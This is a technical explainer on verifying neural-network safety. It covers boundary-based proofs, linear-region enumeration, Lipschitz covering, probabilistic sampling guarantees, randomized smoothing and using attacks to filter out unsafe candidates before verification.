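A homeomorphism is a continuous, one-to-one map with a continuous inverse, so it can stretch and bend a region but cannot fold or tear it. In *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis*, Liang, Ren and colleagues (2022) use this property for networks with as many outputs as inputs, where safety means that the whole output vector stays inside a given safe set. They prove that if the network is a homeomorphism on an input region and maps the region's boundary into the safe set, then it maps the whole region into the safe set.

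A homeomorphism maps the boundary of the input region onto the boundary of the output set. Suppose the safe set is convex and every boundary output is safe. A straight line through any output leaves the output set through a boundary point on each side. Both points are safe, so the output between them is safe too.

Liang and colleagues state the theorem with a weaker condition than convexity. They require only that the safe set be simply connected, meaning that any loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving it. This rules out holes in two dimensions but allows a hollow in three. For example, a thick spherical shell is simply connected, but a network could map the region's boundary into the shell and part of its interior into the unsafe hollow. The theorem therefore needs a stronger condition in three or more dimensions. This does not affect their results, because the safe sets in their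 experiments are boxes, which are convex.

A boundary still has infinitely many points, so the researchers run bound propagation over it instead of testing it. In one example with two inputs, interval arithmetic needed 10,000 cells to prove safety over the full square, but only 400 pieces when applied to the boundary. In a larger network, with ten hidden layers of 100 units, the boundary method took 0.06 seconds, compared with 0.74 seconds for the full input region.

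Checking only the boundary saves less work as the number of inputs grows. With $k$ divisions per side, an $n$-dimensional cube has $k^n$ cells and its boundary has $2n\,k^{n-1}$ pieces, so there are fewer pieces than cells only if $k > 2n$. For ten inputs and ten divisions per side, the boundary has twice as many pieces as the cube has cells.

Some networks, such as invertible residual networks, are homeomorphisms by design. For others, Liang and colleagues use interval arithmetic to check that the determinant of the Jacobian, the table of the outputs' slopes with respect to the inputs, is never zero. A nonzero determinant generally guarantees only that the network is one-to-one near each point, but that is enough for the safety argument because it prevents interior points from mapping to the boundary of the output set. The check requires a smooth network, so it does not apply to ReLU networks.

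Without the one-to-one condition, the theorem fails. For example, $N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ folds the interval from $-1$ to 1 in half at zero. Both ends give an output of 1, but the middle gives 0. Liang and colleagues show the same problem in a network with two inputs, two outputs and seven hidden units, where part of the output set's boundary comes from inside the input square.

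They can still save work on that network. They cut its input square into 40,000 cells and found 31,473 on which the determinant was never zero. They could leave out all of these except the ones touching the edge of the square. That left 9,071 cells, about 23% of the total, and if those are safe then the whole square is. But they had to run the determinant check on all 40,000 cells first, so this saves less work than the 23% suggests. In another experiment, leaving out 56% of the input square cut the time only from 0.052 to 0.046 seconds.

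An ordinary classifier of handwritten digits has 784 inputs and 10 outputs, so it cannot be a homeomorphism. A follow-up paper, *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2023), replaces this condition with a weaker one, that the network be an open map, meaning that it sends every open set to an open set. This ensures that the output set's boundary comes from the input region's boundary. A network is an open map if no layer is wider than the one before, every weight matrix has full rank, and the activation function is continuous and strictly increasing. Sigmoid and tanh qualify, but ReLU does not, because it is flat below zero. For the digit classifier, checking the boundary of an input region is hardly easier than checking the whole region, because a box with 784 inputs has 1,568 faces, each with 783 free inputs.

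When none of these conditions holds, a tester can prove the whole boundary safe and still miss a failure inside it, as the ten-input pocket shows. The pocket's margin is 1 wherever $s$, the sum of the inputs' distances from 0.5, is at least 0.5. Everywhere on the cube's boundary, including its 1,024 corners, at least one input is 0 or 1. That input alone contributes 0.5 to $s$, so the margin is 1. At the centre, the margin is $-1$.

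### The ends of a path through weight space

Safe endpoints can mislead in the same way when the region is a set of weights. Take a network with two linear layers and a single weight in each. For the input 1, its output is $w_1 w_2$, and we can set the safety margin to $h = w_1 w_2 - 0.5$. Now move both weights together from $-1$ to 1, so that $w_1 = w_2 = s$ and

$$h = s^2 - 0.5.$$

Both ends of this straight path are safe, with a margin of 0.5. But at $s = 0$ the margin is $-0.5$, and the network is unsafe for every $s$ between about $-0.71$ and 0.71, which is most of the path. Although the network is linear in its input, its margin is not affine in its weights, because the weights multiply each other.

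Checking the corners of the surrounding box would have revealed the danger. If each weight can range from $-1$ to 1, the margin is $-1.5$ at the two corners where the weights have opposite signs. The path runs diagonally between the other two corners.

Checking the corners is enough for any box of weights in a network with only linear layers, if the margin is an affine function of the output. The margin is then affine in each weight when the others are fixed. From any point in the box, we can move one weight at a time to an end of its range that does not raise the margin, until we reach a corner where the margin is no higher than at the starting point. However, each additional weight doubles the number of corners. If there are ReLU units between the layers, changing one weight can also switch several later units at different values of that weight, so the margin can be lower between the ends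 of the weight's range than at either end.

### Checking a ReLU network piece by piece

A ReLU network is affine on each of finitely many pieces of its input space, though not as a whole. Each input turns some units on and leaves the others off, and a network with $m$ units has at most $2^m$ such patterns. For a fixed pattern, the network is a chain of affine steps, so the condition for each unit to be on or off is a linear inequality in the input. The inputs with that pattern therefore form a piece with flat sides.

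Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a network with inputs $x$ and $y$ and two layers of three units. In one pattern, the first two units of each layer are on and the third is off. The first layer then requires $x > 0$ and $y > 0$, and the second adds $y > x$. The network outputs $-x$ everywhere in this wedge. Six units could give 64 patterns, but only seven occur in this network.

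Where a linear piece of the network overlaps a box, the overlap is a polytope and the margin on it is affine, or concave if the margin compares several classes. In both cases, the minimum is at a corner. If we evaluate the network at the corners of every overlap, we either find a counterexample or prove the box safe.

For the one-dimensional pocket, these corners are 0, 0.501, 0.505, 0.509 and 1, the same five points that a tester finds by reading the weights. In the ten-input example, the pieces meet where an input equals 0.5 or where $s = 0.5$, which gives 2,048 pieces. At every corner of every piece, each input is 0, 0.5 or 1, so there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ corners to check. One of them is the centre of the pocket. If the pocket were shallower, with a margin of 0.5 at its centre, the same 59,049 runs would prove the whole cube safe, but only because we know where the pieces are. Without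 that knowledge, the runs would not rule out a failure between the grid points.

### Why the number of pieces is usually too large

A program does not have to visit the corners one by one. Linear programming, a standard method for minimising an affine function under linear constraints, finds the lowest corner of a piece directly. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, use it to verify networks with one hidden layer. Each unit in such a network switches along one flat surface in the input space, and $N$ of these surfaces divide an $n$-dimensional space into at most

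$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{N}{k}$$

pieces. For a fixed number of inputs, this grows only polynomially with the number of units, but it can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A network with 300 units and five inputs has at most about 20 billion pieces. With 3,072 inputs, the limit for the same number of units is $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

Real networks often have fewer pieces than these limits allow. In *DISCO Verification*, Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues (2021) listed the pieces of small trained networks and mostly found ten to a hundred times fewer than a published theoretical bound. Their program starts with the input box and goes through the units one at a time. If a unit can be on for some inputs in the current part of the box and off for others, the program splits that part in two. After listing all the pieces, the program checks each one separately.

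The number of pieces still seemed to grow exponentially with the number of units. For one network of about two dozen units, trained to multiply seven numbers, a standard solver took 0.05 seconds, while listing and checking the pieces took 244 seconds. The method did better on networks that detect obstacles in small images. With images of 7 by 7 pixels, it finished in 1,406 seconds, while the solver without the list had not finished after 10,000 seconds. Because the list doesn't depend on the property being checked, it can also be reused to check other properties of the same network.

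Girard-Satabin and colleagues found that in some networks a very small number of pieces contained almost 70% of random inputs. They suggest proving those pieces safe first, as a partial verification. This would cover most inputs but could easily miss a small unsafe pocket, which may lie in pieces that random inputs almost never reach.

It is also hard to tell in advance whether a network has few enough pieces to list. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting them exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one piece is NP-hard. So the simplest case (an affine margin, where checking the corners is enough) can be hard to recognise from the weights.

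Branch and bound avoids listing every piece whenever one positive lower bound covers many of them together, but in the worst case it splits until nearly every piece is on its own.

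## What must be added to samples to obtain a guarantee

Most networks are not affine, concave, monotone or one-to-one, and most have far too many linear pieces to list. Samples can still support a guarantee about such a network if the tester adds either a proven limit on how fast the safety margin can change or random selection. With the limit, each safe sample proves that points near it are also safe, and enough samples can prove the whole region safe. Random selection gives a weaker guarantee, that with high confidence at most a small fraction of the region is unsafe.

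### A limit on how fast the margin changes

A number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the margin if, for any two points $x$ and $y$ of the region,

$$|h(x) - h(y)| \le L \cdot \mathrm{distance}(x, y).$$

Suppose a sample has margin $m > 0$. At distance $r$ from it, the margin can be lower by at most $Lr$, so it is at least $m - Lr$, which is positive if $r < m/L$. One run of the network therefore proves that every point closer than $m/L$ to the sample is safe.

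To prove the whole region safe, the tester has to cover it with such neighbourhoods. The cost is easiest to work out if distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, because the neighbourhoods are then cubes with sides of length $2m/L$. If each of $d$ inputs runs from 0 to 1 and every sample has a margin of at least $m$, the tester needs about $(L/2m)^d$ samples. With $L = 10$ and $m = 0.5$, each small cube is 0.1 wide, so ten fit along each side of the region:

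| Inputs | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 5 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 |

These figures assume margins slightly above 0.5, since a point exactly $m/L$ away from a sample could have a margin of zero. If the margins are only half as large, the tester needs twice as many samples along each side, which multiplies the total for ten inputs by 1,024. A region that is only just safe therefore takes the most samples to prove safe. The tester can save some work by using a fine grid only where the margins are low.

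In the one-dimensional pocket example, the steepest slope is 500, so a sample with margin 1 covers every point closer than 0.002, an interval 0.004 wide. Since 250 such intervals exactly fill the region, 251 points placed in the middle of 251 equal cells leave no gap. The point near 0.504 lands in the pocket and returns a margin of about $-0.49$. If all 251 points had returned 1, they would have proved the whole region safe.

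Ruling out the ten-input pocket this way takes far more samples. Moving one input changes the margin at a rate of at most 4, but moving all ten together can change it at a rate of 40, so $L$ is 40 for this distance. With a margin of 1 at every sample, the tester would need about $20^{10}$, or ten trillion, samples.

### Proving the constant and estimating it

A tester cannot obtain a Lipschitz constant $L$ from outputs alone, but can compute one from the weights of a ReLU network. For the distance used here, a layer's weights can multiply the distance between two points by at most the largest sum of absolute incoming weights for any one unit. ReLU never increases distances, so the product of these largest sums over all layers is a Lipschitz constant for the network.

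This product can be much larger than the true maximum slope. In the three-unit network that produces the one-dimensional pocket, each first-layer unit has a single incoming weight of 1, and the output has incoming weights of $-500$, 1,000 and $-500$. The product is 2,000, four times the true maximum slope, so the tester would need just over 1,000 samples instead of 250. With ten inputs, the same fourfold overestimate would multiply the number of samples by about a million.

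Estimating $L$ from the samples, by dividing differences in margin by distances, can give a value that is too low. Every such ratio is at most the true constant, and the slope may be steepest where no sample fell. In the pocket example, every margin on the 101-point grid is 1, so every ratio is 0 and the estimate of $L$ is 0. A single sample would then appear to prove the whole interval safe. Relying on this estimate again assumes that nothing unusual happens between the samples, which was the original problem.

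More elaborate statistics still require an assumption. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) discusses a method that uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, to estimate a lower bound on the distance to the nearest counterexample. The paper points out that this bound is not guaranteed to be sound.

Methods that read the weights can also rely on estimates. Many certifiers use power iteration to estimate how much a layer can stretch straight-line distance. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weight matrix and records how much its length grows. No vector grows by more than the true maximum, so stopping early can give an $L$ that is too small. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, warn that such approximations do not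 guarantee soundness and show that earlier certifiers could be exploited in some circumstances. They wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, and proved that the program meets its specification.

### Covering the boundary of a safe set

In *FI-ODE*, Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) combine samples with proven neighbourhoods in systems that change continuously over time. They want to show that a system which starts inside a given set never leaves it. The set contains all states with $V \le c$, where $V$ is a function of the system's state. If the system's motion never increases $V$ at any point of the boundary $V = c$, the state cannot cross it. The researchers therefore need to check the whole boundary, but not the interior. They note that training the network until it meets the condition at every sampled state does not establish the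 condition for the whole boundary.

They also note that random sampling does not guarantee coverage of the boundary, because independent draws can leave gaps by chance. In the 100-cell, two-input example above, 100 random draws would leave about 37 cells empty on average, and the tester would need about 519 draws on average to hit every cell. Even with a sample in every cell, a sample near one corner of its cell would not cover the opposite corner.

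Huang and colleagues use a grid instead, and proceed in three steps:

1. They lay an evenly spaced grid through the whole state space, with spacing $r$.
2. They keep the grid points in a thin shell around the boundary. They prove that the shell is thick enough for every boundary point to lie within $r/2$ of a kept point in every coordinate.
3. They bound the condition over the small cube around each kept point, using either a Lipschitz constant or CROWN, a bound-propagation method.

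They tested this on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that falls over without constant correction, with a small neural network as its controller. Using a grid spacing of 0.01 over the three state variables, they proved in 3.1 seconds that the vehicle stays within the safe set. They then proved the same for a vehicle whose eleven physical constants could each be up to 2% off. That required a finer grid of states and a grid over the constants, and it took 3,285 seconds, about a thousand times as long.

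The same method works for image classifiers of a special kind, in which ten class scores evolve over time until one of them wins. Huang and colleagues cover the boundary between right and wrong answers in the space of these ten scores, so they avoid having to cover the 3,072-dimensional space of images. A proven limit on how strongly the image can affect the scores accounts for all the permitted changes to its pixels. To keep that limit low, they built the network from layers that cannot increase distances, which makes its Lipschitz constant 1 by design. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, a denser grid certified more images:

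| Check around each sample | Samples | Time (seconds) | Images certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 367,000 | 1.03 | 0% |
| Lipschitz constant | 5.5 million | 1.37 | 27.40% |
| Lipschitz constant | 41.3 million | 2.8 | 33.46% |
| CROWN | 41.3 million | 240 | 42.27% |

CROWN certified more images from the same samples because its bounds are tighter, but it took far longer. Certification required the limit on the Lipschitz constant. A network trained without this limit resisted attacks on 74.81% of the images, compared with 67.45% for the full method, but the researchers could not certify any of them.

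### When every random sample is safe

A tester with no Lipschitz constant can still say something about the size of the unsafe part. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the region is unsafe and the tester draws $N$ points independently and uniformly. Each draw is safe with probability $1-p$, so the probability that all are safe is

$$(1-p)^N \le e^{-pN}.$$

If $p$ is greater than $\ln(1/\delta)/N$, this probability is below $\delta$. A tester who sees $N$ safe draws can therefore conclude, with confidence $1-\delta$, that

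$$p \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

For $N = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the bound is $6.91/10{,}000$, or about 0.07%. The confidence describes the test, not the particular network. If more than 0.07% of a region is unsafe, fewer than one test in a thousand will draw only safe points. The tester must choose the network and the region before drawing the points, because picking a network because it passed on these same points would invalidate the calculation.

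The number of inputs does not appear in the formula, so ten thousand safe draws give the same bound for two inputs as for 3,072. Raising the confidence by reducing $\delta$ from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of draws needed. Lowering the bound on the unsafe fraction can require many more draws. A bound of one in a billion at 99.9% confidence requires 6.9 billion safe draws.

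However, the bound never reaches zero. The ten-input pocket fills about $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$ of its cube, far below the 0.07% bound, so 10,000 draws would almost certainly all be safe. The bound would be correct even though the region is unsafe. About 26 billion safe draws would rule out a pocket of that size with 99.9% confidence, but smaller ones could remain.

### Many boxes at once

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses this calculation to map which parts of a region are safe. Its program, ε-ProVe, draws $n$ random points in a box. It labels the box safe if all the points are safe, and unsafe if all are unsafe. Otherwise it splits the box in two and tests each part with new draws, until the parts reach a minimum size. It leaves any undecided parts out of its list of safe boxes.

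The guarantee is that, with probability at least $\alpha$, no box on the list has more than a fraction $1-R$ of its volume unsafe. For a single box, the chance that $n$ draws wrongly pass it is at most $R^n$. For $m$ boxes, Marzari and colleagues require

$$(1 - R^n)^m \ge \alpha.$$

The experiments used $\alpha = 99.9\%$ and $R = 99.5\%$, so up to 0.5% of each box could be unsafe. A single box would need 1,379 draws. The calculated requirement for up to 10,000 boxes was 3,250 draws per box, and the experiments used 3,500.

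The theorem's guarantee is based on the number of boxes on the final list. Strictly, it should be based on the number of boxes the program tests, because each test of a bad box is another chance to accept it wrongly. The extra draws leave some room for this. With 3,500 draws, the chance of wrongly accepting a bad box is about 2.4 in 100 million, so the 99.9% guarantee still holds for up to about 40,000 tested boxes.

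On three small networks with two inputs, Marzari and colleagues could compare the results with exact calculations:

| Network | Safe share, ε-ProVe | Safe share, exact | Time, ε-ProVe | Time, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model_2_20 | 78.50% | 79.10% | 0.4 s | 234 min |
| Model_2_56 | 43.69% | 44.46% | 0.3 s | 196 min |
| Model_2_68 | 31.07% | 31.72% | 0.3 s | 210 min |

They also ran an exact check on each of the 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had labelled safe for the third network. Two contained unsafe points, which filled 0.031% of one box's volume and 0.0488% of the other's. Both figures are well within the 0.5% allowance, so the guarantee held, but a sound verifier would not have certified either box as safe.

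Exact counting was not feasible for larger networks. On one ACAS Xu network, ε-ProVe labelled 97.47% of the region safe in 27 seconds. A million random samples took 0.6 seconds and gave an estimate of 99.25% for the safe share, but did not show which boxes were safe. For another ACAS Xu network and a robot-navigation network, ε-ProVe labelled the whole region safe, and the verifier VeriNet confirmed both results.

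### When some samples fail

The zero-failure test cannot approve a network after a single unsafe draw. PROVERO, a program by Baluta and colleagues, can approve a network with a few failures, as long as they are rare enough. It takes a threshold $\theta$ for the unsafe fraction, a tolerance $\eta$ and an error probability $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it returns "yes" if the true fraction is at most $\theta$, and "no" if the fraction is above $\theta + \eta$. There is no guarantee for fractions between these values.

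A direct way to do this is to estimate the fraction to within $\eta/2$, which takes more than $12\ln(1/\delta)/\eta^2$ samples. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, that is over 55 million. A few samples suffice when the true fraction is far from the threshold, so PROVERO starts with tests that can settle only those cases. If they give no answer, it narrows the gap and draws more samples. It divides $\delta$ among all the tests it might run, so the total chance of error stays below $\delta$. In the researchers' example, with a threshold of 10% and a true fraction of 30%, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples.

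PROVERO only runs the network, so it works on networks too large for most verifiers. Baluta and colleagues used it on five image classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden units, on which ERAN, then a leading verifier, timed out. On 33 smaller networks, ERAN reached no verdict for more than half of the images when pixel values could change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. PROVERO gave an answer in over 95% of the cases that ERAN left undecided, but it only had to decide whether counterexamples were rare, while ERAN had to prove that none existed.

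In one set of experiments, the threshold was 0.01% and the tolerance 0.1%, so a "yes" showed only that the unsafe fraction was at most 0.11%, with 99% confidence. These runs took about 80,000 samples on average. If every sample is safe, the zero-failure bound gives the same guarantee with about 4,200. The extra samples are worth taking only if the tester wants to tolerate some failures or to get a reliable "no".

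Baluta and colleagues call PROVERO sound because its answers are correct with a probability the user can set, which is a weaker property than the soundness of a verifier.

### From one region to the whole input distribution

The methods so far apply to a region the tester has specified. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (ICML 2025) study how a classifier behaves across all the inputs it is likely to receive. They draw inputs from the data distribution and record, for each one, the network's confidence in its answer and the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. They call this distance the input's robustness.

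Their aim is to show that confident predictions are usually robust. For a confidence level $\kappa$, a distance $\rho$ and a small number $\epsilon$, this means

$$\Pr\big(\text{robustness} < \rho \;\big|\; \text{confidence} \ge \kappa\big) < \epsilon.$$

The zero-failure bound limits the probability that an input is both confident and insufficiently robust, for values of $\rho$ and $\kappa$ fixed in advance. Blohm and colleagues want to choose these values afterwards, from the same samples. If inputs are plotted by robustness and confidence, the failures for any choice of $\rho$ and $\kappa$ form a quarter-plane. They use a result from learning theory to find how many samples are enough, with high probability, to put at least one in every quarter-plane that contains at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data. Any quarter-plane without a sample then contains less than a fraction $\epsilon$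 of the data. Such a set of samples is called an $\epsilon$-net, and its required size does not depend on the number of inputs, the number of classes or the size of the network.

With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both 0.001, the inequality used by Blohm and colleagues requires about 90,000 samples, compared with 6,908 for the zero-failure bound, which tests only one pair of values. A further calculation is needed if confident predictions are rare. If only 1% of inputs reach confidence $\kappa$, and less than 0.1% of all inputs are both confident and insufficiently robust, up to a tenth of the confident predictions could still fail. Blohm and colleagues therefore also use the samples to bound the share of predictions that are confident.

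The meaning of the result also depends on how the tester measures robustness. An exact verifier finds the distance to the nearest change of answer, so the method shows that changes of answer within distance $\rho$ are rare. An attack finds only an upper limit on that distance, so the method shows only that this attack rarely succeeds within $\rho$.

*SAVER*, a toolbox by Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), provides two more sample sizes. It checks whether a network's output lands in a given set with a chosen probability. If the answer is no, it works out how much larger the set must be, and if yes, how much smaller it could be. The number of samples depends heavily on what the tester wants to learn. The following figures are all for a limit of 0.1% and a confidence of 99.9%:

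| What the samples show | Samples |
|---|---|
| One property, fixed in advance, fails on at most 0.1% of inputs (no sample may fail) | 6,908 |
| At most 0.1% of outputs fall outside a set whose size the tester chose from the samples | 12,510 |
| Fewer than 0.1% of inputs fail, for every pair of robustness and confidence values with no failing sample | about 90,000 |
| The measured share of outputs within any distance of the set is within 0.1 percentage points of the true share | 3,800,452 |

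### Random disturbances and adversaries

A limit on the unsafe fraction may be enough for an engineer if the inputs vary at random in a known way. Baluta and colleagues give the example of safety standards for self-driving cars, which could set a maximum failure rate for object-recognition systems. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues add that random disturbances may have no maximum size. If sensor noise can take any value, a verifier may have no bounded region to certify, but a failure probability is still meaningful.

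Whether the limit is low enough depends on how often the system runs and how much harm a failure does. If a system handles a million independent inputs a day, a limit of 0.07% still allows about 700 failures a day. To show that the expected number is at most one a day, a tester would need 6.9 million draws from the same distribution without a failure.

The fraction of inputs that are unsafe is a poor measure of safety against an adversary. An attacker who knows the centre of the ten-input pocket can cause a failure every time, even though random inputs almost never would. Baluta and colleagues themselves raise the objection that an attacker will look for the weakest point, so perhaps only the distance to the nearest counterexample matters. They reply that this distance is very hard to compute for large networks, and that the unsafe fraction is a useful substitute.

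The PROVERO paper measured the largest change to an image at which PROVERO still found counterexamples rare, and compared it with the smallest change at which the PGD attack succeeded. Across 25 images per network, the correlation between the two averaged 0.86, though it was weaker for some large networks and only 0.58 for Inception-v3. The fraction of changed images that are counterexamples can therefore help rank images or networks by how hard they are to attack, but a correlation with one attack cannot show that a particular image has no counterexample.

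A change in the distribution of inputs can be as damaging as an attacker. Suppose a tester samples the ten-input cube uniformly, but in use each of the ten inputs stays between 0.48 and 0.52. Their distances from 0.5 then add up to at most 0.2, so every point the network receives is inside the pocket. The network fails every time, although the uniform test correctly showed that almost none of the cube was unsafe. If the tester knows that no set of points is more than $k$ times as likely in use as in testing, the failure probability in use is at most $k$ times the original limit. In this example $k$ is about $10^{14}$, which makes the new limit too large to be useful.

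Some certificates combine a worst-case claim with a probabilistic one. *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) considers attackers who alter a model's training data. It aims to guarantee that the trained weights stay within a safe set for every alteration up to a certain size. The certificate is itself a neural network, and the method uses sampling to show that it is probably approximately correct, so the guarantee still allows for some chance of error.

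### Certifying an averaged network

Randomised smoothing uses random samples to defend against an adversary, but it changes the classifier. The smoothed classifier runs the network on many copies of an input $x$, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. Small changes to $x$ have a limited effect on the result because they barely change the distribution of the noisy copies.

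We can see this in the one-dimensional pocket example by adding noise spread evenly between $-0.05$ and 0.05. At $x = 0.505$, the original network is unsafe. The noisy copies are spread over an interval 0.1 wide and the pocket is 0.004 wide, so 96% of the copies are safe and the smoothed verdict is "safe". If we move $x$ by a distance $a$, the unsafe share can rise by at most $a/0.1$. It would have to rise from 4% to 50% to change the verdict, which requires a move of at least 0.046, so the smoothed verdict is provably "safe" for every input less than 0.046 away from 0.505.

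The noise gives a known Lipschitz constant without requiring the user to read the weights. In practice, the user has to run the network a finite number of times to estimate the share of noisy copies that give each answer, so the certificate holds with a chosen confidence. When it is correct, it covers every input within the given distance, including those an attacker would choose.

Averaging also changes which networks are good candidates. Baluta and colleagues compare two hypothetical networks that classify the same input. The first network's nearest counterexample is further from the input, but counterexamples fill most of the area around it. The second network has a closer counterexample but few in total. Smoothing gives the wrong answer with the first network and the right one with the second. This is their strongest case for measuring the unsafe fraction, because here the fraction directly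 determines the answer users receive.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. In the pocket example, anyone who runs the original network at 0.505 without the noise and averaging will still get the unsafe output.

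## Sampling and attacks as a filter for unsafe candidates

Testing points can be useful even when it doesn't guarantee safety, because one point with an unsafe output shows that a region is unsafe before anyone runs a verifier on it. Engineers often have many candidates to check, each a network paired with a region. They might have one classifier and boxes around a thousand images, or a hundred versions of a controller and one set of operating conditions.

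### The procedure

For each candidate, the filter works as follows:

1. Draw points in the region, at random or on a grid, and compute the safety margin at each.
2. Run a gradient attack from several starting points, for example the samples with the lowest margins and some random ones.
3. If a point appears to have a margin of zero or below, confirm that it lies in the region and run the actual network on it.
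4. If the margin is still zero or below, reject the candidate and keep the point as evidence.
5. If no point survives this check, pass the candidate to the verifier.

The third step matters because a search often runs on a substitute for the actual network. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) describes a search for counterexamples in a pruned copy of the network, with many of its weights removed. Using the copy made the search faster for most problems, and the copy did not have to be a good classifier. But the original network may correctly classify an input that the copy gets wrong.

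Verifiers can raise false alarms too. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with a small two-input network. The verifier first computes a lower bound of $-2.1$ on the margin and returns a possible counterexample. Running the network on that input shows that the output is acceptable, so the verifier has to split the problem. After two rounds of splitting, it returns another input, which is a real counterexample.

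Rounding can also change the result. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same input could give slightly different outputs on different hardware. A margin just below zero during the search may therefore be just above zero in the check. Ideally, the tester runs the check on the hardware and software that will be used in practice. A tester could also reject every candidate with a margin below, say, $10^{-6}$, but this stricter requirement may reject some safe candidates.

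A counterexample that the check confirms proves the candidate unsafe, even if the search that found it relied on guesswork or contained bugs. The filter therefore never rejects a safe candidate, but it can pass an unsafe one, as the pocket examples showed.

### When the filter saves time

Suppose there are $N$ candidates, the filter takes $f$ seconds per candidate and the verifier takes $v$. If the filter rejects a share $r$ of the candidates, the total time is $Nf + (1-r)Nv$, compared with $Nv$ without the filter. The filter saves time if

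$$r > \frac{f}{v}.$$

For example, suppose 40 of 100 candidates are unsafe and the verifier needs 100 seconds for each candidate. Checking them all takes 10,000 seconds. If a filter that takes 1 second per candidate first rejects 36 of the unsafe ones, the total falls to 6,500 seconds: 100 for the filter and 6,400 for verifying the remaining 64. The break-even share is 1%, because rejecting one candidate saves 100 seconds of verification, which is as long as the filter takes to run on all 100.

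Four of the 64 survivors are still unsafe, and the tester does not know which. The unsafe share has fallen from 40% to 6.25%. That share depends on how many of the original candidates were unsafe, as well as on the filter. If 90 of the 100 had been unsafe and the filter had again caught nine out of ten of those, 19 candidates would have survived, 9 of them unsafe.

A longer attack on the 64 survivors could save at most another 400 seconds, by catching the last four unsafe candidates. It would therefore save time overall only if it added less than 6.25 seconds per survivor.

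The rule uses average times, but an attack can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample and runs to its time limit if it finds none. In *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026), PGD took almost no time on vulnerable cases and the full 60 seconds on robust ones. The paper's method, VSCAN, had a median time of 10 to 12 seconds. If a verifier took 10 seconds on every case, an attack like this with a 60-second limit would have to reject more than 86% of the cases to save time. With a one-second limit, it would need to reject only about 9%.

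The verifier's time also varies, and the saving depends on how long it would have spent on the rejected candidates. This can be the entire time limit, because a verifier may search an unsafe region for a long time without finding a counterexample. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several tools on 500 image problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. One was Oliva, which Zhang and colleagues built. It uses branch and bound, starting with the parts most likely to contain a counterexample.

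| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 | 129 |
| Oliva | 284 | 44 | 172 |

Oliva refuted 37 more problems than α,β-CROWN. A sound verifier cannot prove an unsafe region safe, so at least 37 of α,β-CROWN's 129 undecided problems must have been unsafe. A filter that caught those 37 would have saved up to 37,000 seconds and replaced 37 undecided results with refutations.

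But Oliva proved 80 fewer problems. Zhang and colleagues argue that searching for counterexamples first should add little time when there are none, because the tool has to check the same parts anyway, only in a different order. The two tools differ in more than their search order, so these results do not show that the order is why Oliva proved fewer. Still, a tool that is good at finding counterexamples may be a poor replacement for a verifier. Developers can use both by running the first tool briefly as a filter and then passing the remaining candidates to a stronger prover.

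### A measured saving

*Veriphi* (2026) compares verification with and without an attack stage on 512 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The verifier was α-CROWN, a form of bound propagation that adjusts its linear bounds to tighten them. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1, and the attacks found counterexamples for 40% of the images.

| Method | Average time per image |
|---|---|
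| α-CROWN alone | 1.21 s |
| Attack first, then verification | 0.22 s (0.08 s attack, 0.14 s verification) |

The attack takes 0.08 seconds per image and the verifier takes 1.21, so the filter saves time if it rejects more than 6.6% of the images. It rejected about 40%. The measured speed-up is 5.5-fold, which is an 82% reduction in running time, although the paper gives 85%.

The cost rule predicts a much smaller gain. If every image took the verifier 1.21 seconds, rejecting 40% of them would reduce the average to $0.08 + 0.6 \times 1.21 = 0.81$ seconds, a speed-up of only 1.5. The unsafe images may have taken the verifier far longer. If the 0.14 seconds is an average over all 512 images, the survivors took about 0.23 seconds each, and the rejected images would have needed about 2.7 seconds each when α-CROWN ran alone. Or the verification stage may have differed between the two runs in some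 other way. The experiment supports attacking first, but the filter alone may not explain the 5.5-fold speed-up.

### Random points and gradient attacks

PEREGRiNN, from the University of California, Irvine, was an early verifier with a sampling stage. It draws points uniformly from the region, runs the network on each and stops if any output is unsafe (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020, *PEREGRINN*). If it finds no counterexample this way, it continues the proof search. On 300 MNIST problems with a limit of 300 seconds each, PEREGRiNN solved 206, and the next best tool, nnenum, solved 172.

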